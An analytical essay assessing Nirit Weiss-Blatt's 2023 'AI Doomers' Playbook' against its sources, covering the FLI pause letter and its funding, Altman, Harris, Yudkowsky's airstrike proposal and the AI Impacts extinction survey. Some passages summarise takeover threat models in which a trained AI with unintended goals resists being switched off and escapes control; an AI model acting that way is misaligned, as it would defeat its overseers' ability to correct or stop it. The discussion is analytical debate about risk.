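# Nirit Weiss-Blatt's "The AI Doomers' Playbook"

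## The essay, its author and the events of spring 2023

*The AI Doomers' Playbook* is an essay by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, which the technology blog Techdirt published on 14 April 2023. She accuses prominent people who warn of an AI catastrophe of spreading fear without evidence, and says that some of them make a living from it and that newspapers and magazines help them. People already used "AI doomer", usually pejoratively, for someone who warns that AI may kill or disempower humanity. Weiss-Blatt turned the term into a seven-part checklist.

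Weiss-Blatt writes about how people talk about technology rather than how it works. According to Freethink's author profile, *Nirit Weiss-Blatt*, she is a former research fellow at the University of Southern California's school of communication and journalism. She wrote a book on the "techlash", the public backlash against large technology companies, and writes a newsletter called AI Panic, her term for public alarm about AI that she considers out of proportion to the evidence.

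Six weeks before the essay, Weiss-Blatt wrote a guide to AI headlines for Techdirt, which also published the essay. The guide, *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?*, borrowed a list of ten ways journalists frame AI, from "Gate to Heaven" to "Frankenstein's Monster/Pandora's Box". In a comment under the article, she told readers to ignore or criticise both extremes. She also thought that people who exaggerate what AI can do and people who fear it reinforce one another. The April essay keeps that idea but directs nearly all its criticism at the fearful side.

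People who worry about existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, reason roughly as follows. Several companies want to build AI that outperforms people at almost all intellectual work. Engineers train such systems instead of writing their rules by hand, and they cannot reliably check what goals a trained system has picked up. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. So a system far more capable than people, with a goal its developers never intended, might take control and keep it. Critics dispute most of these steps, and in 2023 many of them doubted that chatbots were relevant to this risk.

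Chatbots brought the argument over AI's dangers into the newspapers. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month the New York Times ran an article by the historian Yuval Noah Harari with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of social media. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training models stronger than GPT-4. The "pause letter" is dated 22 March, and on 29 March Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the early 2000s that advanced AI may kill everyone, thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME he called for a shutdown that governments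 should be ready to enforce by airstrike. Weiss-Blatt's essay followed about two weeks later.

### What the essay contains

Weiss-Blatt begins with the press. She writes that it is funny when a British tabloid raises the alarm about psycho chatbots, but that the New York Times and TIME are now doing the same thing with more prestige, and that within days the public conversation has gone from calling for a pause to talking about bombing data centres.

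Weiss-Blatt then gives examples, using Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to illustrate "AI Panic Marketing". She lists remarks in which he calls AI frightening and explains them as salesmanship, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. She takes this point from the journalist Brian Merchant and supports it with Joseph Bernstein's earlier observation that alarm over disinformation on Facebook supported the company's pitch to advertisers.

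Weiss-Blatt discusses Harris and Yudkowsky under "AI Panic as a Business" and treats them more harshly than Altman, who has something to sell besides panic. She argues that for "the worst kind of doomers", panic is the product, the career and the source of income. Her prime example is the institutes of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with given resources and is a large source of money for work on AI risk. In the same part, she attacks the pause letter and cites critics of it and of Yudkowsky. Two of these critics, Yann LeCun and Spencer Ante, worked for Meta, which has its own AI products. She gives their affiliations but doesn't ask who gains from their opinions, a question she does ask about Harris and Yudkowsky.

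The essay closes with the checklist and a prediction that doomers will never admit a mistake.

"The AI Doomers' Playbook" does not contain some things that readers may associate with Weiss-Blatt. It gives no p(doom) figures (people's stated probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe of this kind) and cites no survey of experts or the public. It includes Harris's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, but no comparison with pandemics. The pandemic comparison became prominent six weeks later, through the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk.

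### Her objections to the pause letter

Weiss-Blatt complains that the letter consists of rhetorical questions instead of an argument, that it contains no evidence that advanced language models pose "an unprecedented existential risk", and that nobody weighed the downsides of a pause.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) contains four rhetorical questions in a row, about propaganda, jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and loss of control of civilisation. Weiss-Blatt quotes the one about nonhuman minds. But the letter also makes an argument about the burden of proof, so it is wrong to say that it has "only rhetorical questions". The drafters argue that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, and that greater possible effects require stronger grounds for confidence. They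 say this confidence is missing because laboratories are racing to build systems that even their makers cannot understand or reliably control. OpenAI had itself written that independent review and limits on the growth of computing power might become important "at some point", and the drafters say that point is now. They then propose measures including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, audits, watermarks and liability for harm. One can reject all this; a laboratory might reply, for example, that no technology ever met such a standard in advance.

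She is partly right about the evidence. The drafters cite twelve works for their opening claim of "profound risks to society and humanity". Two of these, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, are long arguments about future systems and contain no measurements that would settle the question. Others deal with bias, labour markets and the social harms of existing language models. Some of the cited researchers rejected the letter, as Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The sources do not show that the language models of 2023 were a danger to human survival, but the drafters did not quite claim that. The phrase "existential risk" appears only in the footnotes and in signatories' job titles, and the demand concerns systems more powerful than GPT-4.

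Her complaint about the downsides of a pause holds up best. The letter contains no estimate of the delayed benefits, lost business or ground given to rivals, only the assurance that society can meanwhile enjoy an "AI summer" with the systems it has. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published two weeks before Weiss-Blatt wrote, filled some of the gap. In it, the staff answer that six months is too short for other countries to catch up, and point to the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA and then resumed under agreed rules. They also concede that the governance measures they want will take longer than six months. This discussion of trade-offs is thin and still includes no estimate of what would be lost.

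### Who paid for the Future of Life Institute

Weiss-Blatt next writes that a $10 million donation from Musk "launched" the institute in 2015, and that the Musk Foundation, "the biggest donor by far", supplied 3.5 million euros of the institute's 4 million euro budget for 2021. Musk once compared AI to summoning a demon. "Due to this", she concludes, the institute's mission is to lobby against extinction, misaligned AI and killer robots.

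The institute existed before Musk's donation. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a page in its database of American tax filings, lists income of $201,329 for 2014. Musk's gift came on 15 January 2015 and was meant to pay for a global research programme, according to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). The mistake is easy to make, since even the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) gives the date as 2015 in one place and 2014 in another. "Launched" is also fair in a looser sense, because Musk had promised about fifty times the institute's 2014 income.

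The 2021 figures are nearly right, but the total is misleading. Alexander (2022), in *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year*, found a gift to the institute of $4 million (about 3.5 million euros at that year's exchange rate) in the Musk Foundation's tax filing. Intellispect, a site that breaks down such filings, lists $670.5 million in contributions to the institute for 2021, of which $665.9 million was not cash. The remaining $4.6 million or so is roughly 4 million euros, so whoever compiled the budget figure that Weiss-Blatt used probably counted only cash.

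| Contributions to the institute in 2021 | Amount | Musk Foundation's $4 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | about $4.6 million | about 86% |
| Everything, including cryptocurrency | $670.5 million | about 0.6% |

The rest came from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. According to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, he gave $665.8 million in cryptocurrency. Weiss-Blatt reported a donation of about $665 million in a December 2024 article. It dates from 2021, the year whose budget she had quoted, though in the article it could be mistaken for a later gift that overtook Musk's. The tax data do not give the exact date, but Buterin was giving away similar tokens that May. In *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*, McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021) date his transfer to an Indian Covid relief fund to 12 May.

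The institute did not realize the cryptocurrency's full paper value, and it booked a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021. It still ended the year with assets of $537 million, more than a hundred times what Musk's foundation had given. On its *Finances* page, the institute now calls Buterin "our largest donor by far", almost the same words Weiss-Blatt used about Musk.

In 2022 the institute took in only about $10,000, according to its annual report, and covered its spending from the endowment that Buterin's gift had created. The staff who drafted the pause letter a few months later were therefore paid mostly with Buterin's money. Musk also had ties to the institute. Alexander lists him as an adviser, he signed the letter, and Reuters was still calling his foundation a major donor. But none of this supports Weiss-Blatt's inference from his donations to the institute's mission, which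 she asserts in three words.

The full sum would have helped Weiss-Blatt's case had she known it, since half a billion dollars is a far more impressive example of money behind AI alarm than four million euros. The salary figures on ProPublica are mixed evidence for the charge that panic pays. They show no compensation for the institute's officers in any year up to 2020, then $466,421 for its president, Max Tegmark, in 2022.

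### The seven criteria

The definition grew out of a question on Twitter. On 2 April the AI researcher Gary Marcus asked whether he counted as a doomer if he doubted that robots would take over but feared that a flood of plausible misinformation would undermine democracy. Weiss-Blatt answered with a list. In her order, and lightly paraphrased, a doomer is someone who

1. makes up fake scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity;
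2. does not bother to have any evidence for them;
3. has watched or read too much science fiction;
4. says that AI, because of its God-like power, should be stopped;
5. holds that only he and a few "chosen ones" can stop it;
6. concludes that scared or hopeless people should support his endeavour, with a dollar sign in brackets to show how;
7. lives in "a tradeoff-free fantasy land".

The item on trade-offs comes from Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst. He says that doomers like vague top-down schemes that put the burden of proof on innovators, and that they rarely discuss how the schemes would work or what trade-offs they would involve.

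Weiss-Blatt writes that to count as a doomer, "you need to meet all criteria." Marcus doesn't meet all seven, so he isn't a doomer by her definition. She says Harris and Yudkowsky do.

This definition has a serious flaw at the start, because the two sides disagree about whether the scenarios are fake and whether there is evidence for them. Someone who believes that AI may well kill everyone could accept the whole list and reply that it describes nobody he knows, because he thinks the scenarios are sound and has reasons for them. Anyone who applies the label to him must already have decided that he is wrong, so the label cannot help to show that he is, although the essay's last lines use it that way when they talk of doomsday cultists.

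A second difficulty is that Weiss-Blatt names Altman first in what she calls "not the full list of AI doomers", yet he does not ask for AI to be stopped. His company builds it, and in the remarks she quotes he calls it potentially very good as well as potentially terrible. Under her rule, a person who lacks even one of the seven items is not a doomer, and she leaves Altman out without comment when she names those who meet all seven. Perhaps she meant him only as an example of frightening advertising. If so, the essay describes two different things, a sales technique and a creed, and the checklist fits only the creed.

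It may not fit her remaining examples either. She never quotes Harris or Yudkowsky saying that only he can stop AI, or asking frightened people for money. Harris signed the pause letter, which would give the job to regulators and independent auditors rather than a chosen few. Marcus, who has been cleared of the charge, also signed the letter, which she treats as a prime example of doomerism.

The best defence of the list is that it was never meant to be taken this seriously. It is a joke with a point, written in reply to a tweet, and the science-fiction item can hardly be read any other way. Most readers in April 2023 would have recognised the style it mocks: a vivid story of the end of the world, a machine with divine powers, a demand to halt everything and no mention of the drawbacks. Without the sneer, a few of the items would make decent questions, such as what the evidence is, what drawbacks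 the proposal has and whether the speaker earns money from it.

Weiss-Blatt's later use of "doomer" fits this looser reading. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), a review of a documentary, she calls half a dozen people doomers without checking any of them against the seven points. But if the list is shorthand for a style, the rule about meeting every criterion no longer holds, and neither does the verdict that Harris and Yudkowsky score seven out of seven.

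## The essay's main examples compared with their sources

Weiss-Blatt bases her case against Altman, Harris and Yudkowsky on a few quotations. Most are accurate word for word, but some lack context, and her conclusions about what the speakers wanted often go beyond what they said.

### Altman and the marketing argument

The most alarming remark Weiss-Blatt quotes from Altman is "lights out for all of us", which she correctly labels as his bad case. He said it in January 2023, when the journalist Connie Loizos asked him in an interview about the best and worst cases for AI. He called the best case so good that it was hard to imagine, and after giving the bad case he added that in the short term he worried more about accidental misuse. Much of what Weiss-Blatt quotes alongside the remark is not about the end of the world. Altman tells ABC News that he fears large-scale disinformation and cyberattacks,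 which is close to the worry for which she excuses Gary Marcus.

In the Los Angeles Times column on which Weiss-Blatt relies, Brian Merchant argues that the head of OpenAI talks like this about his own product because the company gains more than anyone if people believe the product can remake or unmake the world. In his view, frightened customers are no problem for a company that sells "fearsome power". Weiss-Blatt also applies Joseph Bernstein's point about Facebook to AI, arguing that alarm about superintelligence encourages investors and future employees to believe that OpenAI may be able to build it.

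This is called criti-hype, criticism that reinforces a company's exaggerated claims about its product by repeating them. Weiss-Blatt doesn't use the word, although she twice quotes Lee Vinsel, the historian of technology who coined it, against Harris. A reader used it in the comments on Techdirt and gave a good example, in which someone warns that AI will wipe out most jobs and an executive buys it because he thinks he will never have to pay wages again.

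People can produce criti-hype without bad intentions. The Facebook critics Bernstein discusses, for example, had nothing to sell to advertisers. So the argument shows at most that alarm can help sales. That isn't enough to support Weiss-Blatt's claim that Altman voices alarm in order to sell, which she makes when she writes that his frightening language "is part of its marketing strategy".

The comparison with Facebook is also loose. Facebook's critics feared its power to persuade, which is the same thing its advertisers wanted to buy. A warning about superintelligence combines a claim that the system will be very powerful with a claim that its makers may lose control of it. Power attracts buyers, but a possible loss of control is an odd selling point. Weiss-Blatt partly acknowledges this difficulty when she replaces Bernstein's advertisers with employees and investors, who might join a company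 because the stakes are high.

Altman's earlier statements count against the stronger claim. In February 2015 he wrote in his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI was founded that December and had no commercial product until 2020. Weiss-Blatt quotes a 2016 story in which Altman describes his supplies for the end of the world, including guns, gold and gas masks, and names an attack by AI as one of the scenarios his friends discuss when drunk. She uses the story to show that his later remarks should surprise nobody, but it is better evidence that he already talked this way before OpenAI had anything to sell.

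That doesn't settle the matter. A new research organisation needs donors and scientists, and a terrible danger that only careful people can handle gives them a strong reason to fund or join the organisation. Altman may have believed what he said and also noticed that it was useful.

More recent events show that alarm about AI can harm the companies, which is evidence against the idea that it is simply good advertising. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the AI laboratories as "in full panic" because they thought the public disliked AI and feared that both American parties would rush to slow or stop it. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned after four months at the company, warning that AI could end humanity. The warning drew 142 million views on X, and politicians as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz called the dangers serious.

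This evidence is about 2026, though, and Altman may have calculated differently in early 2023, when OpenAI was looking for customers and Congress had barely noticed it. A company may also benefit from its chief executive's warnings even if a departing employee's warnings hurt it. Axios notes that critics still hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing" when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions to speed up development. Merchant's argument still plausibly explains why the warnings did OpenAI little harm at first. But Weiss-Blatt has no internal document or colleague's account showing that Altman planned them as advertising, and she infers his motive from the benefit to OpenAI.

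### Harris and the nuclear comparison

Weiss-Blatt writes that Harris began a lecture in March 2023 by stating, "What nukes are to the physical world … AI is to everything else." Steven Levy, who was in the audience, reported the line as the text of the opening slide in his critical WIRED article *How to Start an AI Panic*. In a recorded version of the talk, Harris and his co-presenter, Aza Raskin, credit the line to their friend Yuval Noah Harari, and the wording is "the virtual and symbolic world" instead of "everything else". The Daily Beast's opinion piece *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023), which makes much the same case against Harris as Weiss-Blatt does, also traces the line to Harari.

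The longer ending makes the comparison clearer. Raskin says that laws, nations, religions and friendships all depend on language, so a machine that can tell persuasive stories would be like a "zero-day vulnerability" in human society, a security hole that attackers can exploit before anyone has a fix. He then predicts that 2024 will be "the last human election", because afterwards whoever has the most computing power will win. Weiss-Blatt could have made a stronger criticism of that prediction than of the slide, because it names a specific year and Raskin supports it with little more than a description of how campaigns might use chatbots.

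Weiss-Blatt describes Harris and Raskin's lecture as one about how AI could wipe out humanity. In the recorded version, Raskin explains what he calls the "AGI apocalypse", in which an AI that outperforms people at most things improves itself and escapes control. He says this is a real concern, but not what the talk is about. The examples that follow are cloned voices, automated hacking, and a Snapchat chatbot that gives cheerful advice to a user posing as a 13-year-old about a trip with a man 18 years older. But Harris still makes extinction a prominent theme. He opens with a survey figure about it and returns to the figure near the end, when he compares humanity to passengers boarding an unsafe plane.

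The speakers' proposals are milder than their imagery. Harris says they want to slow the public release of large language models, and that this is "not about stopping the research" or about not building AI. That is hard to reconcile with Weiss-Blatt's finding that he meets all seven of her criteria, one of which is that AI should be stopped. He did sound more radical a month after her essay. The Daily Beast reports that he heartily agreed when the broadcaster Glenn Beck compared AI to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings* and suggested throwing it into the volcano.

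Weiss-Blatt objects to the slide on the grounds that Harris no longer needs evidence "that AI is worse than nuclear power", since thinking of the analogy makes it true in his mind. The slide compares AI with bombs, not power stations, and doesn't say that AI is worse. But she is right that an analogy is not evidence of danger.

The speakers also use the comparison with nuclear weapons to show how severe they think the problem could become, and Harris uses it to argue that international limits are possible. He says that people who knew about the bomb in 1944 would have expected either the end of the world or a bomb in every country. Instead, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and governments signed treaties against testing them. He compares releasing chatbots to the public with testing bombs above ground. If rival states once agreed to limit a technology that both wanted, such agreements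 are at least possible.

The analogy with nuclear weapons doesn't show how likely an AI catastrophe is or how it would happen. Physicists could explain how a bomb destroys a city, and the bombing of Hiroshima proved them right. The case for extinction by AI rests on a chain of reasoning that no comparable event has confirmed.

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons also acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Harari told a festival audience in September 2023 that atom bombs "could not make decisions", while AI can (Fortune, 2023). Raskin points out in the lecture, and again in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, that nukes don't build stronger nukes but AI can help to build stronger AI. Harris adds that a bomb needs uranium, whereas AI is more like calculus, which is available to everyone. They present these differences as reasons to worry more. But Harris's point also weakens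 the argument from treaties, because governments can monitor a scarce metal far more easily than something everyone can learn.

The Daily Beast complains that the comparison leaves out benefits such as carbon-free nuclear energy, and that opposition to nuclear power did great harm. That is a fair warning about the damage excessive caution can do, but a less fair description of the lecture. Harris and Raskin mention medical discoveries and cleaning up microplastics, though they spend far more time on the dangers.

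### The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its extinction statement in May 2023. It calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both signed it. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the statement is only 22 words long because the signatories did not agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message.

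In December 2023 Weiss-Blatt objected that the statement "claimed AI is as risky as pandemics and nuclear war". Read strictly, the statement is about what should be a priority, not about whether the risks are equal. A danger can deserve priority because it is likely, would be terrible, or has hardly anyone working on it. Someone who thought extinction by AI much less probable than another pandemic could sign without contradiction.

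But at least one signatory read the statement roughly as Weiss-Blatt did. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He thought it posed "a similar risk to pandemics and nuclear war", worth taking seriously but no cause for panic, and that was what he thought he had signed. The headlines about extinction surprised him, although the statement uses that word.

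Weiss-Blatt's reading was easy to arrive at. The statement's brevity brought many people together, but it also hid how little they agreed on. The statement offers no evidence for grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Pandemics have killed millions, and atomic bombs have destroyed two cities. The case for extinction by AI depends on forecasts about systems that did not yet exist, and famous signatures cannot substitute for a historical record.

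### Yudkowsky and the airstrike

At the start of her essay, Weiss-Blatt writes that the New York Times published "If we don't master AI, it will master us" and TIME published "Be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky's TIME article was titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. The airstrike appears deep in a paragraph about an international ban, but a reader of Weiss-Blatt's essay would take the phrase for a headline. A few lines later, she shortens his position to "data centers should be bombed", which is her paraphrase, although she puts it in quotation marks.

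In the original paragraph, Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down the large chip clusters that companies use to train AI, set a limit on computing power, and lower it as training methods improve. He wants immediate multinational agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad, and he wants every such chip sold to be tracked. If a country "outside the agreement" builds a cluster, he says governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and be willing to destroy the data centre from the air.

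Weiss-Blatt's second reason for saying that Yudkowsky was "explicitly advocating violent solutions" is his demand that preventing extinction by AI be "considered a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". She quotes him accurately. He says that this priority should be made explicit in diplomacy, and that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. This position is extreme even in context.

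Yudkowsky answered in Twitter replies, which the forum post *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* collects. He argued that all law rests on force and that a writer who proposes a law should admit it. He said that "violence" ordinarily means unlawful force, so people who call a treaty a call for violence are punishing him for being honest about the force it relies on. He also denied having proposed nuclear strikes. He meant that governments should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. The Daily Beast wrongly wrote that he had called for "theoretical nuclear strikes on server farms", a mistake Weiss-Blatt did not make.

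He gave a fuller account in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He writes that lawful force is predictable and avoidable; for example, someone who pays his taxes does not get shot. He also argues that a lone attacker could not prevent extinction, because work would continue in every other data centre. He says that in 2023 he mentioned the airstrike because a treaty that nobody will enforce is worthless, and because wars have started when one country misjudged what another would fight over. He calls the phrase "bombing datacenters" a fabricated quotation.

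Weiss-Blatt's paraphrase erases a real distinction between states and lone attackers. Yet "lawful" is a generous description of Yudkowsky's example. A treaty normally binds the countries that sign it, and this airstrike would hit one that had not signed. Yudkowsky concedes that such a threat would be extraordinary, and cites Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. A reader of a repost of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* answered that no treaty had sanctioned that attack and that it broke international law. Even if everyone agreed that Israel was right, this would only show that the attack was useful, which doesn't make it lawful.

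Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about the same point. Some compared the plan to enforcing the ban on biological weapons and expected diplomacy and sanctions to come long before any bombs. Others replied that attacking countries that never joined a treaty cannot count as enforcing it. One reader pointed out that the answer depends on how likely doom is. If it is more than 99% certain, as he took Yudkowsky to believe, then even a much higher risk of nuclear war is worth accepting. If it is less than 20% likely, which was his own estimate, the plan is "absolutely insane". I think Weiss-Blatt and Yudkowsky also disagree mainly about this probability. She considers the danger imaginary, so she sees only the bombing in the proposal.

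Weiss-Blatt's later articles do not always restore the context. In December 2024 she printed the demand to shut down clusters, the demand to shut down training runs and the airstrike line as three consecutive sentences in a single quotation. She did not mark that she had cut the mentions of the agreements and the country outside them. In April 2026 she quoted the airstrike line correctly, but ended the article by complaining about "advocates for 'bombing data centers'", with the phrase again in quotation marks.

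### The arguments she leaves out

Weiss-Blatt quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion in TIME that everyone will die, calls it an "apocalyptic fantasy" and moves on to people who agree with her. She never mentions his reasons. He writes that researchers needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that making a superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He also argues that engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive a failure to make superhuman AI safe.

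One of them, the writer Michael Shermer, does offer an argument. He tells Yudkowsky that people are far more likely to die from lightning, bee stings or collisions with deer than from AI. This is true of past deaths, but they are very weak evidence about the kind of machine Yudkowsky was warning about, which nobody has built yet.

One commenter on Techdirt complained that Weiss-Blatt lists people's one-sentence claims and then calls them ridiculous. "Ants will wipe out humanity" is easy to laugh at, he wrote, but if someone adds that ants are spreading a deadly, antibiotic-resistant bacterium, the claim is worth discussing. He also argued that humans are smarter than chimpanzees, and that this has gone badly for the chimpanzees. He said Weiss-Blatt replied that Techdirt would stop ridiculing doomers when they stopped making ridiculous claims.

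Her more serious answer is that whoever predicts extinction must prove it. Weiss-Blatt repeatedly asks for evidence in the essay, and in 2026 she quoted with approval the newsletter writer David William Silva, who calls human extinction by software "an extraordinary claim requiring extraordinary evidence". A commenter called Joe T. had already made the same argument under the essay. He wrote that doomers offer hypothetical scenarios without showing that any of them is likely, and he saw no need to refute a prediction made without evidence. The first commenter asked him what evidence could look like if the dangerous system does not exist yet and its arrival would mean extinction. In that case, the prediction can only be supported by history, analogy and logic.

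The demand has real force against Yudkowsky. He writes that AI will kill everyone, not just that it might, and that certainty needs more support than a few paragraphs in a magazine. Even sympathetic readers felt this. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum showed the article to four friends who did not work on AI. One found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, and another thought the article overwrought and missed some links in the argument, although both favoured safeguards.

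The demand for proof is weaker against Harris, who claims less. He compares AI companies to drug and aircraft makers, and wants them to show that a product is safe before they release it, rather than leave citizens to prove that it is dangerous. A person can accept that rule without predicting extinction, just as a regulator can refuse a drug without predicting that it will kill anyone. Weiss-Blatt would have to argue that the rule is wrong for AI, perhaps because it would keep useful products from people who need them. Yudkowsky did give reasons for his claims, and a critic still has to say what is wrong with them, whoever has the burden of proof.

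## Expert surveys, extinction probabilities and studies of news coverage

Weiss-Blatt's essay cites no surveys, but her next Techdirt article, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, is largely about one. It was published twelve days later, on 26 April 2023. In their lecture, Harris and Raskin refer three times to a finding that half of more than 700 leading researchers saw a 10% or greater chance of human extinction from AI. Weiss-Blatt calls this "a FALSE claim". She had gone through the survey's anonymised answers, so readers can check this criticism against numbers.

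The figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that Katja Grace co-founded. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group emailed about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) replied. To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions. Only 149 people answered the general question about extinction, which asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%. Another 162 people estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

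### The 81 researchers

Weiss-Blatt quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that only 81 people put the probability at 10% or higher. She doesn't say which question they answered, but 81 is exactly half of 162, so it was almost certainly the one about losing control. This is a fair correction to Harris and Raskin, because anyone who hears "half of over 700" will imagine some 350 worried researchers, but it doesn't show that "half" is wrong.

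The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 162, it is 7.7 percentage points. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues confirm in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents were assigned questions at random. So if all the respondents had answered this one, between 42% and 58% would probably have said 10% or more, which is a wide range but not a serious flaw.

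The survey also included a broader question, which Weiss-Blatt leaves out. Respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and estimate the likelihood of various long-run effects on humanity. Of the 559 people who answered, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example. That is about 268 people instead of 81. A quarter put the chance at zero.

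A more serious problem is that only 536 of the 738 people who started the survey finished it, and the extinction questions came late. If all 202 who quit would have answered below 10%, the share answering 10% or more would fall from 50% to 36%. Grace has since replied to her critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people dropping out can hardly have biased the results because 95% of respondents reached the end. But that figure comes from the 2023 survey, and the figure for 2022, the year Weiss-Blatt was writing about, was 73%.

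### The people who never replied

Most of the uncertainty comes from the 83% who did not reply. Nonresponse bias occurs when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not, and a larger sample does not fix it. Suppose half of the 17% who replied put the risk at 10% or more. They make up 8.5% of everyone AI Impacts contacted. The true share could then be anywhere from 8.5%, if none of the nonrespondents agreed with them, to 91.5%, if all of them did. Narrowing that range requires some assumption about the nonrespondents.

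Neither extreme is believable. For the true share to be only a quarter, about 20% of the people who didn't reply would have to put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 50% of those who did. Grace gives reasons to doubt such a big difference. The invitations were vague and didn't mention risk. In 2023, only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median as everyone else, 5%.

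This is good evidence that worried activists did not produce the 5% median. It is weaker evidence for the claim that half of researchers say 10%, and it cannot rule out that people who find the subject silly ignored the email. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part why they had done so. Only twelve answered, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from other problems. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to settle much, but their answers show that some researchers do stay away because of their opinions.

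Grace also argues, correctly, that a response rate of 15 to 17% is normal for a large survey of experts, but this only means that other surveys have the same problem.

So Harris could have said that half of the 162 conference authors who answered one particular question put the risk at 10% or more. The survey does not support the broader claim about "half of AI researchers", for which Weiss-Blatt wanted the New York Times and TIME to print corrections.

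### Wording, money and a larger survey

Weiss-Blatt complains that "disempowerment of the human species" is vague and that the questions set no deadline. The first complaint has held up well, since Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. She thinks it may be a small part, because some respondents described other disasters in their comments. In the Twitter thread promoting the lecture, Harris turned the result into a 10% chance that "EVERYONE DIES", which is not what the researchers were estimating.

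The figure he chose is also odd. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could end or disempower humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the median estimate for losing control was 10%, compared with 5% for all the ways together. Anyone who quotes only the 10% has picked the more frightening of two inconsistent answers. AI Impacts suggests that the difference was noise between two groups of respondents, or the common mistake of finding a specific story more believable than a general one.

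The missing deadline mattered less than Weiss-Blatt thought. In October 2023 Grace and colleagues repeated the survey with authors from six publication venues, and 2,778 people replied, 15% of those contacted. This time some of them got a version limited to the next 100 years. Their median answer was 5%, and 41% said 10% or more. The share answering 10% or more was 47% for the general question without a deadline, 51% for the question about losing control and 38% for the broader one about extremely bad outcomes. About half of respondents therefore again answered 10% or more in a survey almost four times as large, but only for some of the wordings.

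Weiss-Blatt also criticizes AI Impacts over its funding. The group received money through Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and from donors close to the effective altruism movement, and Grace has written that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity". Weiss-Blatt compares the group to an anti-vaccine activist doing research on vaccine safety. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics raised similar concerns about the 2023 survey, and some suspected that the movement had influenced the framing of its questions about existential risk. Grace replied that such questions should not crowd out all others but that at least one survey should ask them.

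In the FAQ she adds that money for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it is spent on paying respondents, which makes the sample less biased. This answers a charge of deliberate rigging but doesn't fully answer the milder worry that people who already fear extinction will write different questions and choose different headlines from people who don't. The better defence is that AI Impacts published its questions and data, so Weiss-Blatt could count the answers herself. Her objections about the sample and the wording don't depend on who funded the survey.

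In 2023 Weiss-Blatt wrote that it was "not a coincidence" that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey. That objection no longer applies, because the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the 2022 and 2023 results together in October 2025.

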